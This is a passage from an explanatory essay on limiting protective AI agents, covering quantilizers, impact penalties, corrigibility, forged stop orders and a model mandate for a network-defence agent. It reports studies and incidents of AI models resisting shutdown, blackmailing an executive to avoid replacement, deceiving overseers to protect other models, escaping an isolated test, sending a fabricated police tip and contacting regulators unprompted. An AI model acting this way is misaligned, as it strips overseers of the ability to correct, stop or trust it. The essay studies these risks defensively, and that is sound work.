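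Their method can favour security measures too. In a 2008 study they estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, below the $1 million to $10 million that American regulators normally accepted. They estimated that armed air marshals on passenger flights cost about $180 million for each life saved, far above that range.

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2011 that standard risk assessment can mislead when applied to terrorism, because an attacker's plans depend on what the defender does. If airports stopped screening passengers, the previous decade's record would be of little use in predicting attacks in the next. Mueller and Stewart partly avoid this problem because their break-even calculation doesn't need a forecast. They work out how many attacks there would have to be without the measures for the measures to be worth their cost. But the assumed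 45 per cent still has to allow for attackers who move to a less protected target.

Rare catastrophes are a more serious difficulty. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard found in 2013 that the sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, so a very few attacks account for much of the harm. They estimated that, over the previous four decades, the chance of at least one attack somewhere in the world as deadly as that of September 2001 was between 11 and 35 per cent. A long period without such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. If an attack costs $200 billion, roughly the damage of September 2001, the spending in Mueller and Stewart's example breaks even at one such attack every 14 months. For a nuclear explosion that costs $5 trillion, it breaks even at one every 30 years.

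Those numbers still make the case for spending all $75 billion look weak, since much of the money did nothing to prevent a nuclear attack. But they don't show how much to spend on guarding nuclear material. The calculation is most useful for comparing measures against the same threat, such as cockpit doors and air marshals, because uncertainty about how often terrorists attack affects both estimates.

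### Why "good enough" can still be extreme

Researchers have also tried to build stopping points into AI agents. The oldest idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that people and animals often "satisfice", meaning they take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. An AI agent could likewise accept an option that meets a target level of safety.

The elderly woman has a 10 per cent chance of serious harm each year, and nobody can prevent two of those percentage points. Her daughter tells the home assistant to give her at least a 95 per cent chance of staying unharmed this year. Handrails, a phone filter and company on icy days would achieve 95.5 per cent, and keeping her indoors would achieve 97. Both plans meet the daughter's target, so a satisficer has no reason to prefer the handrails and takes whichever plan it considers first. If it considers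 simple plans before complicated ones, it may well lock her in.

If the target is too high, the assistant has no stopping point. No plan can give the woman a 99 per cent chance, so an assistant with that target would keep searching or adding restrictions. Stuart Armstrong pointed out another weakness in a 2011 essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. An agent that wants only to reach its target may turn itself into a maximiser, or build one, because a maximiser is quite likely to reach the target. The satisficing rule limits how much safety the agent demands, but not the methods it uses to achieve it.

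### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that stays closer to ordinary behaviour. The designer starts with a base distribution, a list of possible actions and their probabilities, based for instance on what careful people do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they should achieve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. It imitates people when q is 1 and becomes a maximiser over everything they might conceivably do as q approaches zero.

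Suppose a company has records of 1,000 responses by its administrators to suspicious logins, and its AI agent quantilizes over them with q at 5 per cent. The agent ranks the responses by how well they should stop an intruder and picks one of the top 50 at random. In one of the 1,000 cases, a panicking administrator locked out the whole staff. That response may well rank near the top because it also stops intruders, but the agent will choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 50, which is 20 times the administrators' rate of 1 in 1,000.

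The same reasoning limits every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to measure, provided the amount of harm is never negative. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm from the agent's choice is at most 1/q times the expected harm from a choice drawn from that distribution. If q is 0.05 and administrators' responses cause an average of £30 of disruption, the agent's responses cause an average of at most £600. Taylor also proved that, when the designer doesn't know how harmful each action is, no other way of choosing from the base distribution that guarantees this limit achieves the goal better on average.

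The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one human response in a million causes a disaster, an agent with q at 5 per cent may cause one in every 50,000 decisions, and it makes decisions much faster than people do. The bound also weakens when a harm builds up over several choices. Over ten separate choices, the limit on how much the risk can multiply rises from 20 to 20^10, or about 10 trillion, which guarantees nothing. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole plans, but then somebody has to supply a realistic distribution of plans. A realistic distribution is even harder to supply for new kinds of attack, because nobody has yet responded to them.

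AI companies use a looser version of this idea when they train a language model with rewards and penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. The usual penalty measures the average drift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and doesn't cap how much likelier any single output may become. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, a model can score arbitrarily well under a penalty on average drift while being no more useful than before.

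### A charge for changing the world

An impact penalty leaves the agent free to consider unusual actions but deducts points for large changes. In *Conservative Agency* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a version called attainable utility preservation. The agent gets several auxiliary goals besides its real one, which can be random, and loses points whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

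R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/S) × Σ |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, wait)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s. Q<sub>i</sub> is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i afterwards, which the formula compares with how well it could achieve that goal after waiting instead. S is the sum of the Q<sub>i</sub> after waiting, which keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so the penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them.

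Suppose the home assistant earns 2 points for warning the woman about a phone scam and 3 for taking over her bank account. It also has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it waits. Warning her barely changes either value. Controlling her money would raise them to 16 and 14, a total change of 10 relative to the original total of 20. If λ is 4, the penalty for taking the account is 2 points, which leaves 1, so the assistant warns her. If λ is 1, taking the account leaves 2.5 points, so it takes the account.

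In small simulated worlds, the penalty stopped agents from actions like pushing a box into a corner from which they couldn't retrieve it. In a 2020 follow-up, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in a larger world of growing patterns. A single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects there, with a modest loss in performance.

For a protector, though, the penalty measures the assistant's abilities when it should measure those of the person being protected. If the assistant locks the front door and keeps the key, the woman can no longer go out, but the assistant can still do nearly everything it could do before, so the penalty is tiny. The designer would need auxiliary goals that represent what she could do, which is much harder than choosing some at random. The penalty can also discourage a rescue. When a pan is about to catch fire, switching off the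 stove at the last moment counts as a large impact because it leads to a very different future than waiting would. The reward for preventing the fire has to outweigh that penalty.

### Tolerable risk from AI

Regulators and AI companies have begun to apply the engineers' upper limit to AI systems themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to set criteria in advance for deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable.

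In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered whether companies should use limits like HSE's, which combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They thought such limits most directly express what society cares about, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks from advanced AI reliably enough to base decisions on these limits alone. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a certain level of help with making a biological weapon, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

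It is difficult to show that an AI system meets HSE's limit for large accidents, a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the risk is below this limit, the developer would need about 15,000 years of operation without such an accident. Running 15,000 copies for one year isn't equivalent, because the copies share the same flaws and could all fail in the same unusual situation. Engineers at a chemical plant can instead estimate this risk by combining the known failure rates of valves and alarms, but AI developers have few comparable figures for what goes on inside a model.

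Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a company can't tell from passing one how strong its safeguards need to be. An upper limit alone also omits ALARP's main requirement, the duty to keep reducing risk below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable. A company whose model falls just below the intolerable level would have no duty to take a cheap precaution that made it safer, much as an American reactor operator would have no general duty to keep doses well below the limits once ALARA was gone.

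## Resisting tampering while accepting correction

An intruder who breaks into a company's network will often try to switch off the AI agent that defends it. An administrator who finds that the agent has blocked the payroll system for no good reason will also try to switch it off. The agent has to resist the intruder to protect the network, but it has to yield to the administrator or the company loses control of it. It therefore needs tamper resistance, the ability to withstand attempts to disable or alter it, but must still let its legitimate principals disable or alter it.

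Anyone may press the red stop button beside an escalator, because the danger is easy to see and an unnecessary stop is usually harmless. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that even this button can fail in two opposite ways. In February 2026, people at a station in Massachusetts walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he later died. But a needless stop can injure riders. Needless stops are the bigger worry for a guard, because the people it is meant to keep out are the most eager to stop it.

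### What a corrigible agent does

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default reasons it would have to resist. They list at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
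3. It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, including in any new agents it creates.

Corrigibility therefore requires some tamper resistance. An intruder who disables the administrators' stop button has broken a safety measure, so a corrigible agent should try to get the button working again.

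The simplest way to build such an agent would be to give it points for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but the number of points is hard to set. Suppose the network agent expects 100 points if it keeps running, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the administrators will stop it. It could cut that chance to 10 per cent by misleading them, but would then expect only 95 points for running. It gains by misleading them if shutdown earns it fewer than 77.5 points. With the same loss, it could instead alarm them and raise the chance to 50 per cent, which benefits it if shutdown earns more than 112.5 points. If manipulation did not reduce the agent's points, only a shutdown reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives.

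An agent with that payoff is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. This is safe for the administrators but bad for the network, because the agent also has no reason to stop an intruder from pressing it.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would work, because the agent would still have reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

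In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley proves that an agent that meets a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, even when this leaves it worse off in other ways. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that such an agent compares what it expects to happen if the button is pressed with what it expects if it isn't, and acts on which it prefers. Thorstad contrasts this with his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. Its preference seems to depend on whether he has asked. An agent like that would guard the network until told to stop, which is what the company wants. But the dog can see who is asking, whereas a network agent may be told to stop by a stranger who sounds just like its owner.

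### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for a machine to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

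Suppose the network agent is deciding whether to lock out most of the staff overnight. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that this would gain the company 10 points and a 20 per cent chance that it would lose the company 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the administrators always judge correctly, announcing the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, because they will stop it whenever it would do damage. The agent therefore does better by leaving the administrators in charge.

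This advantage comes from the agent's uncertainty. If it were certain that the lockout was a good idea, it would gain nothing by asking, and the slightest chance of a mistaken refusal would make asking worse than acting. At 80 per cent confidence it should still ask administrators who judge wrongly up to a third of the time. At 98 per cent, it should ask them only if they are wrong less than about 4 per cent of the time. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently, as mistakes that happen mostly when little is at stake.)

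They accept that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. A protective agent could easily treat an adult like the toddler. An assistant that has watched an elderly woman for years may be very sure what is good for her and have a low opinion of her judgement, and in this model such an assistant no longer gains by deferring.

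An agent can also be uncertain about how to achieve its goal and still resist correction of the goal itself. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, yet resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. A home assistant that is unsure which measures best prevent injury would likewise learn a lot from the woman's falls but nothing from her complaints.

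Clark treats human override as an obstacle to nearly any goal that an agent regards as settled, but accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal would prefer to defer to humans, provided they are rational enough.

In the game, a human's decision to switch the robot off is evidence that the plan was bad, but a bolt of lightning that switches it off provides no evidence about the plan. An intruder's forged stop order also provides none, because it doesn't reflect what the company wants.

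### When the stop order may be forged

Suppose the network agent receives an order to stop and puts the chance that an intruder forged it at q. Obeying a forgery causes a loss L, and defying a genuine order causes a loss G. Obeying therefore costs qL on average and resisting costs (1 − q)G, so resisting does less harm when

qL > (1 − q)G, or q > G/(L + G)

If L is 100 and G is 500, the threshold is 500/600, or 0.83. The agent should obey unless it is at least 83 per cent sure the order is forged.

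G is large here because a genuine stop order may mean that the agent is malfunctioning, and an agent that ignores it could do almost anything afterwards. But if the agent's only instruction is "keep the network safe" and it follows this literally, it gives no weight to the company's loss of control and sets G to zero. The threshold then falls to zero, so any suspicion justifies resistance, and there will always be some suspicion because no channel is perfectly secure.

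Higher stakes make obedience harder to justify, even for an agent that does count G. If the agent protects a power grid and L is 10,000, the threshold is about 5 per cent, so if one stop order in ten is forged, the agent should resist every order it can't check.

Suppose the company now authenticates its orders with a digital signature, so that every genuine order passes the check and only 1 per cent of forgeries do. An order that passes then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a forgery, and the agent should obey it. An agent with G at zero would still resist, so a secure stop channel works only if the mandate also gives some weight to the owner's control.

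The company can also reduce L by having the agent leave its existing defences in place when it stops, or by having a second guard take over, so that a forged order does less damage. Cutting L from 10,000 to 1,000 raises the threshold from 5 to 33 per cent.

The agent could also check with a second administrator before it stops. This is often sensible, since a phone call is far less disruptive than either mistake. But an agent that can keep asking for confirmation can put off its own shutdown indefinitely, and a delay is most dangerous when the agent itself is causing the harm.

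### Do today's models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked AI models to solve maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

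Palisade later tested 13 models. Thorstad reports that without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results, because they came from a single task in which nothing important was at stake, and one model accounted for most of the persistent resistance.

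Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the models were simply confused about which instruction took priority. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about complying | 7% |
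| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the problems | 100% |

The 7 per cent looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted any delay as a failure, including attempts to submit answers early. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

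Palisade largely agreed. Its researchers had never claimed to find a survival drive, and they also thought the models resisted mainly to complete the task. But they pointed out that the instruction about priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model. They added that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain where the behaviour came from.

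Neither team gave the models a protective mandate, but their shared explanation matters for anyone who writes one. In the last row of the table, Gemini complied every time because the work was already done. Guarding has no such end point, so an agent that resists shutdown until its task is complete could resist for as long as the mandate lasts. This is an inference from a maths test, and someone should test it on an agent that is actually guarding something. More encouragingly, a clear order of priority worked even while the task was unfinished.

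### Blackmail and the protection of other models

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses. In one scenario, a model with an ordinary business goal learned from company emails that an executive planned to replace it. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent.

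The researchers had removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, and they had seen nothing similar in real use. In another version, they gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement had the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. One wrote that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement's priorities, a doubt that might also make a human guard refuse to hand over to a successor. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, so trying to finish a task doesn't fully explain the blackmail in this scenario.

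Chin describes a follow-up from May 2026 in which Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate in its test fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the newest Claude models score at or near zero on the original scenario. The Jerusalem Post reports that the improvement has held across later releases but Anthropic still treats the problem as active. A near-zero score on a published test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude blackmailed far less often in the 2025 study when its reasoning indicated that it thought it was being tested. In audits of recent models such as Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has used a method that translates a model's internal representations into readable text, which may reveal that the model suspects a test even if it doesn't say so.

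Researchers at two University of California campuses came closer to studying protection itself, although the models they tested weren't told to protect anyone. Toback's *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company told a model to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to save itself or another model, for example by deceiving the people in charge. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt hadn't mentioned protecting the other model. The tested models had learned about their relationship with it from documents.

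These scenarios were also staged, so they show that the behaviour can occur, but not that it is common. They are still a warning to a company that plans to have one AI agent switch off another that misbehaves, because the supervising agent may protect the other one instead.

### Tamper protection with an owner's override

Makers of security software have dealt with a simpler form of the conflict for years. Intruders often gain administrator rights on a computer, so Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike's Falcon can prevent even administrators from turning them off on the computer itself. The owner can override this from a separate management console. Microsoft's console can put a machine into a troubleshooting mode that ends automatically after a few hours, and CrowdStrike's can issue a code for uninstalling Falcon.

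With this arrangement, the software only has to check that the order came through a channel that an intruder on that machine doesn't control. It doesn't have to judge the motives of whoever is at the keyboard. The console then becomes the most valuable target on the network, since anyone who takes it over can switch off the protection everywhere at once. An owner who loses access to the console may also be unable to remove the software.

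Authentication shows who sent an order, but not whether they were entitled to send it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic disputed the reasons but, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Nobody doubted where that order came from. An AI agent that receives conflicting orders from its owner and a government can't decide which to follow by checking signatures.

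### The CrowdStrike outage

The most expensive failure of deeply embedded protection so far came from a genuine but faulty update, which CrowdStrike sent to customers of its security program Falcon on 19 July 2024. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early so that malicious software can't get in first. The update made Falcon try to read a 21st item in a list of 20, and a fault of this kind in the kernel crashes the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, because Falcon loaded again.

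CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time. Encrypted machines needed recovery keys, which some companies kept on servers that had also crashed.

An authenticated channel couldn't have prevented this, because the update did come from CrowdStrike. The program runs in the kernel, which makes it hard for an intruder to disable but also made the faulty update hard for owners to undo. The outage shows that an owner needs a way to remove a protector that is failing, as well as one that is disobedient. One outage doesn't prove that such protection does more harm than good, since nobody can count the break-ins it prevented.

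CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages and to give customers more say over when they install them. Microsoft has been working on ways for security products to run outside the kernel. But slower updates leave some machines exposed to new attacks for longer, and a program outside the kernel may be easier to disable.

### Stopping the agent from outside

A company can also put the means of stopping an agent where the agent can't reach it. Chin recommends shutdown mechanisms that don't depend on the agent's agreement. For example, the network agent's access rights might expire every hour unless an administrator renews them. The administrators could then stop the agent by not renewing its rights, even if it disagreed. But an intruder can also disable the agent by blocking the renewals, so the company still has to weigh L against G when it decides how long the rights should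 last.

External controls can also fail when an agent is more capable than their designers expected. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke out of a test of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. An off switch is of little use to an owner who doesn't know that its own agent is the one to stop.

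The law adds little so far. Perez examined 40 laws, guidelines and other instruments for governing AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems, but such provisions rarely specify who may use it and when. Perez also reviewed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. When the system was an agent, what was missing was usually the technical ability to stop it. Two language models classified the incidents, so these figures are approximate.

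### An AI whose goal is to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes reversing the usual incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its second. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The inner one would be deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one would be as strong as possible. An AI too weak to leave the inner sandbox would do its work, while one capable enough to be dangerous would get out and shut itself down. For instance, developers might set up a website that triggers shutdown when first visited, so that an AI that gained unrestricted web access would visit it and shut down.

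Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent dangerous AI, and is frank about how much it assumes:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI leaves the sandbox and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

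The last assumption is the hardest to believe. A company whose useful agent keeps switching itself off has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on an AI that escapes years later, and that an AI might waste effort trying to get out, though he thinks designers could limit this.

The proposal is particularly unsuitable for a guard. A network defender has to understand how to break into systems, so an inner sandbox that opened to anyone with dangerous hacking skills might let it out immediately. The defender would also have a reason to help an intruder who offered to switch it off.

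## How to write a bounded protective mandate for an AI agent

A company that tells an AI agent to "protect this network" leaves the agent to decide what belongs to the network, which threats to guard against, how much protection is enough and what it may do to people to provide it. These are largely the questions Baldwin asks about security, and the company can answer them in writing before it switches the agent on.

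In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. In one example, an agent given the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. The agencies recommend "clear, constrained objectives with explicit 'do-not-do' rules". The model mandate below applies that advice to the network agent from the earlier examples.

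### A model mandate

1. Asset and beneficiary. The agent protects the customer database, the payroll system and the website for the company. It must not protect one of them by putting another out of use for more than 30 minutes.
2. Threats. It acts against break-ins, malicious software and the theft or destruction of data, whether by outsiders or employees. It does not look for other wrongdoing.
3. Tolerated risk. In each incident it stops adding measures once it puts the chance of losing data below 2 per cent. If its estimates for the year add up to more than 10 per cent, it tells the head of IT but keeps to the same limit.
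4. Means and perimeter. It acts only on machines, accounts and connections in the company's register, and only with the tools listed there, which include decoys. It never enters, probes or disables anyone else's system. It does not acquire access rights, money or computing power, or create other agents.
5. Responses. It uses the mildest response that satisfies clause 3.
   - (a) At any time, it may warn people, demand a new login or block one outside connection for an hour.
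   - (b) When it has evidence of an attack in progress, it may suspend one account and disconnect up to five machines for up to 30 minutes. If malicious software is spreading and no administrator answers within five minutes, it may also disconnect, for 30 minutes, one section of the network that the register marks as safe to disconnect. It may not repeat a measure against the same target within 24 hours without approval.
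   - (c) Anything longer, wider or irreversible, including deleting files or logs and rebuilding machines, needs approval from an administrator whom the measure does not concern.
6. Reports. It tells the administrator on call about every measure under 5(b) within a minute, or the security officer if the measure concerns that administrator. If it comes across a danger outside clauses 2 and 4, it reports it to the security officer and does nothing else. It contacts nobody outside the company.
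7. Accepted risk. The head of IT may accept any risk by signed order, and the agent then stops acting against it. Nobody may accept a risk that comes from their own conduct.
8. Stop orders. It obeys at once any stop order that an administrator signs through the management console. It adds no further measures, hands over a summary and leaves existing measures in place until an administrator whom they do not concern lifts them.
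9. Self-preservation. It has no duty to keep itself running. It must not copy itself, resist replacement or preserve these instructions, even as a way to protect the network.
10. Review and expiry. The mandate and the agent's access rights end after 90 days unless the head of IT renews them, after reviewing what the agent did and what it can reach.

### What to protect, and how well

Without clause 1, the agent could protect the customer database by shutting down the payroll system for a week. The clause can't stop the list of assets from growing, though. The database depends on a backup server, which depends on a supplier, so an agent could treat both as part of the database, much as Britain came to guard the sea routes to India.

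An agent that can read everyone's traffic could find plenty of misconduct that has nothing to do with security. Clause 2 prevents this form of mission creep, but "theft of data" could be read to include an employee emailing a file home to finish at the weekend.

Clause 3 prevents an endless search for one more measure and sets the level of risk against which necessity is judged. Unlike ALARP, it doesn't require cheap precautions once risk is below that level. The company can still buy them, but the agent may not impose them on the company's staff.

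Even with a limit on the risk from each incident, the total risk can be large. If the network has 50 incidents a year and each leaves a 2 per cent chance of losing data, the chance of at least one loss is about 64 per cent. The clause therefore includes a yearly total. However, the agent makes the estimates, and an agent that leans toward action may put a risk at 3 per cent when a careful analyst would put it at 1 per cent. Administrators can compare its estimates with what happened afterwards, but if losses are rare, they may need years of records to detect a bias.

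### What the agent may do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, required an agent and its user to agree on a scope covering goals, side effects and when to ask for approval. It allowed no exceptions, even if going outside the scope seemed to be in the user's interest. It also prohibited hacking, deception and acquiring resources unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorised them. A decoy server is a form of deception, so clause 4 has to permit decoys explicitly.

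Clause 4 prevents the agent from gathering power in the name of defence. But the boundary of a modern network is unclear, because it may include rented cloud services and employees' own phones. An agent that can edit the register can also change that boundary, so somebody else has to keep the register. The six agencies likewise advise companies to "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges".

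The ladder in clause 5 keeps the agent from doing lasting damage on a guess. The agencies recommend that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which steps need a person's approval, and clause 5 does this in advance. Three weaknesses remain:

- A temporary measure can become permanent through repetition, as Egypt's state of emergency did. The 24-hour rule limits this, but only for the same target.
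- A measure can be reversible when its effects are not. Reconnecting a machine takes seconds, but if it was controlling a furnace, the damage may already be done.
- People stop reading requests when they get too many. OpenAI warned that constant confirmations could train users to approve everything.

Clause 6 covers an agent that sees something alarming outside its job. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 emailed regulators about apparent fraud before its user could intervene. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic has since disclosed a real case, in which one of its models sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip in July 2026 that went unnoticed for 72 days.

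An agent that may only report can still steer the company's decisions by making every report sound urgent. The company therefore needs records the agent didn't write. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't alter the logs, and the same TechRadar article, by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, suggests checking an agent's account of its actions against the logs of the systems it used.

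### Who can overrule it

Suppose the company wants to keep an insecure old machine running for a month because a factory depends on it. An agent without clause 7 would treat that decision as another hazard, like the assistant that locks in an elderly woman because she likes to walk on ice. With clause 7, however, a head of IT who is tired of alerts may accept every risk, and an intruder who steals the head of IT's signing key could use it to accept the risk of their own attack.

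Clause 8 ensures that people can stop the guard. It requires a signature and leaves blocks in place because of the forged-command calculation, but anyone who captures the management console can still switch off the guard.

Clause 9 is stricter than the *Model Spec* of October 2025, which barred models from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals. That version still let a model consider them where doing so was "strictly instrumental to following the chain of command", meaning the ranked instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. This exception covers nearly all the risk of self-preservation in a guard, which, like Omohundro's chess robot, has reason to value survival as a means to its task. Clause 9 rules out self-preservation even as a means, and leaves tamper protection to the console. The agent could still become hard to replace without breaking the clause, for instance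 if nobody else understood the network's settings.

The last clause addresses what Kovalsky, an engineer at the security firm Netskope, calls "authority drift", in which an agent's access grows as people connect it to new tools and nobody adds up the total. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* cites the August 2025 theft of access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent. The thieves used its broad and rarely reviewed access to take data from more than 700 organisations. The 2025 *Model Spec* also required a "shutdown timer" in every scope. But an expiry date works only if somebody reads the review, and renewal can become routine. American presidents have renewed the Iran emergency every year since 1979. An expiry date also gives intruders a day on which the agent may be switched off, so the company should decide on renewal a few weeks early.

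### Three incidents

#### An outside attack

At two in the morning, a salesperson's account begins to install unknown software on other machines. The agent suspends the account, disconnects the four affected machines and tells the administrator on call. It now estimates a 1.5 per cent chance of losing data. Disconnecting the whole company would lower that to 0.5 per cent, but clause 3 requires it to stop.

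Ten minutes later the software turns up on twelve more machines, and the estimate rises to 9 per cent. The agent is not allowed to disconnect all twelve individually, so it asks for approval. After five minutes without an answer, it disconnects the sales section, which the register marks as safe. The administrator wakes up at 2.25 and approves rebuilding the machines.

If nobody had woken up, the first disconnections would have lapsed at about 2.30 and the software could have spread again. The mandate therefore depends on the company paying someone to answer the phone at night. If the company won't, it has to allow longer disconnections and accept that a false alarm may shut its sales staff out until morning.

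#### A suspicious administrator

An administrator starts copying the customer database late one evening and asks the agent to delete the firewall logs. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. In the administrator's case, deletion falls under 5(c), and she can't approve a measure that concerns her own conduct.

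The agent requires her to log in again, and she succeeds because she is the administrator. The login rules out a stolen password but not a dishonest employee. If the agent still estimates the chance of theft at well above 2 per cent, it suspends her account for 30 minutes and tells the security officer. If she has permission and is moving the database to a new server, the head of IT can accept the risk, and she loses a few minutes.

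A malicious administrator could sign a stop order before touching the database. The agent would obey, and the company would have to rely on a console that automatically alerts the other administrators whenever someone stops the agent. Requiring two signatures would prevent one administrator from stopping the agent alone, but it would also make a malfunctioning agent harder to stop at night. For an agent this powerful, requiring only one signature seems better.

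#### A shutdown order during an attack

Suppose that in the first incident a signed stop order arrives at 2.12, while the software is spreading. The agent estimates that stopping will raise the chance of losing data from 9 to 25 per cent, but it stops anyway. The four machines stay disconnected, and the agent includes the estimate in its summary so the administrator can restart the agent if the order was a mistake.

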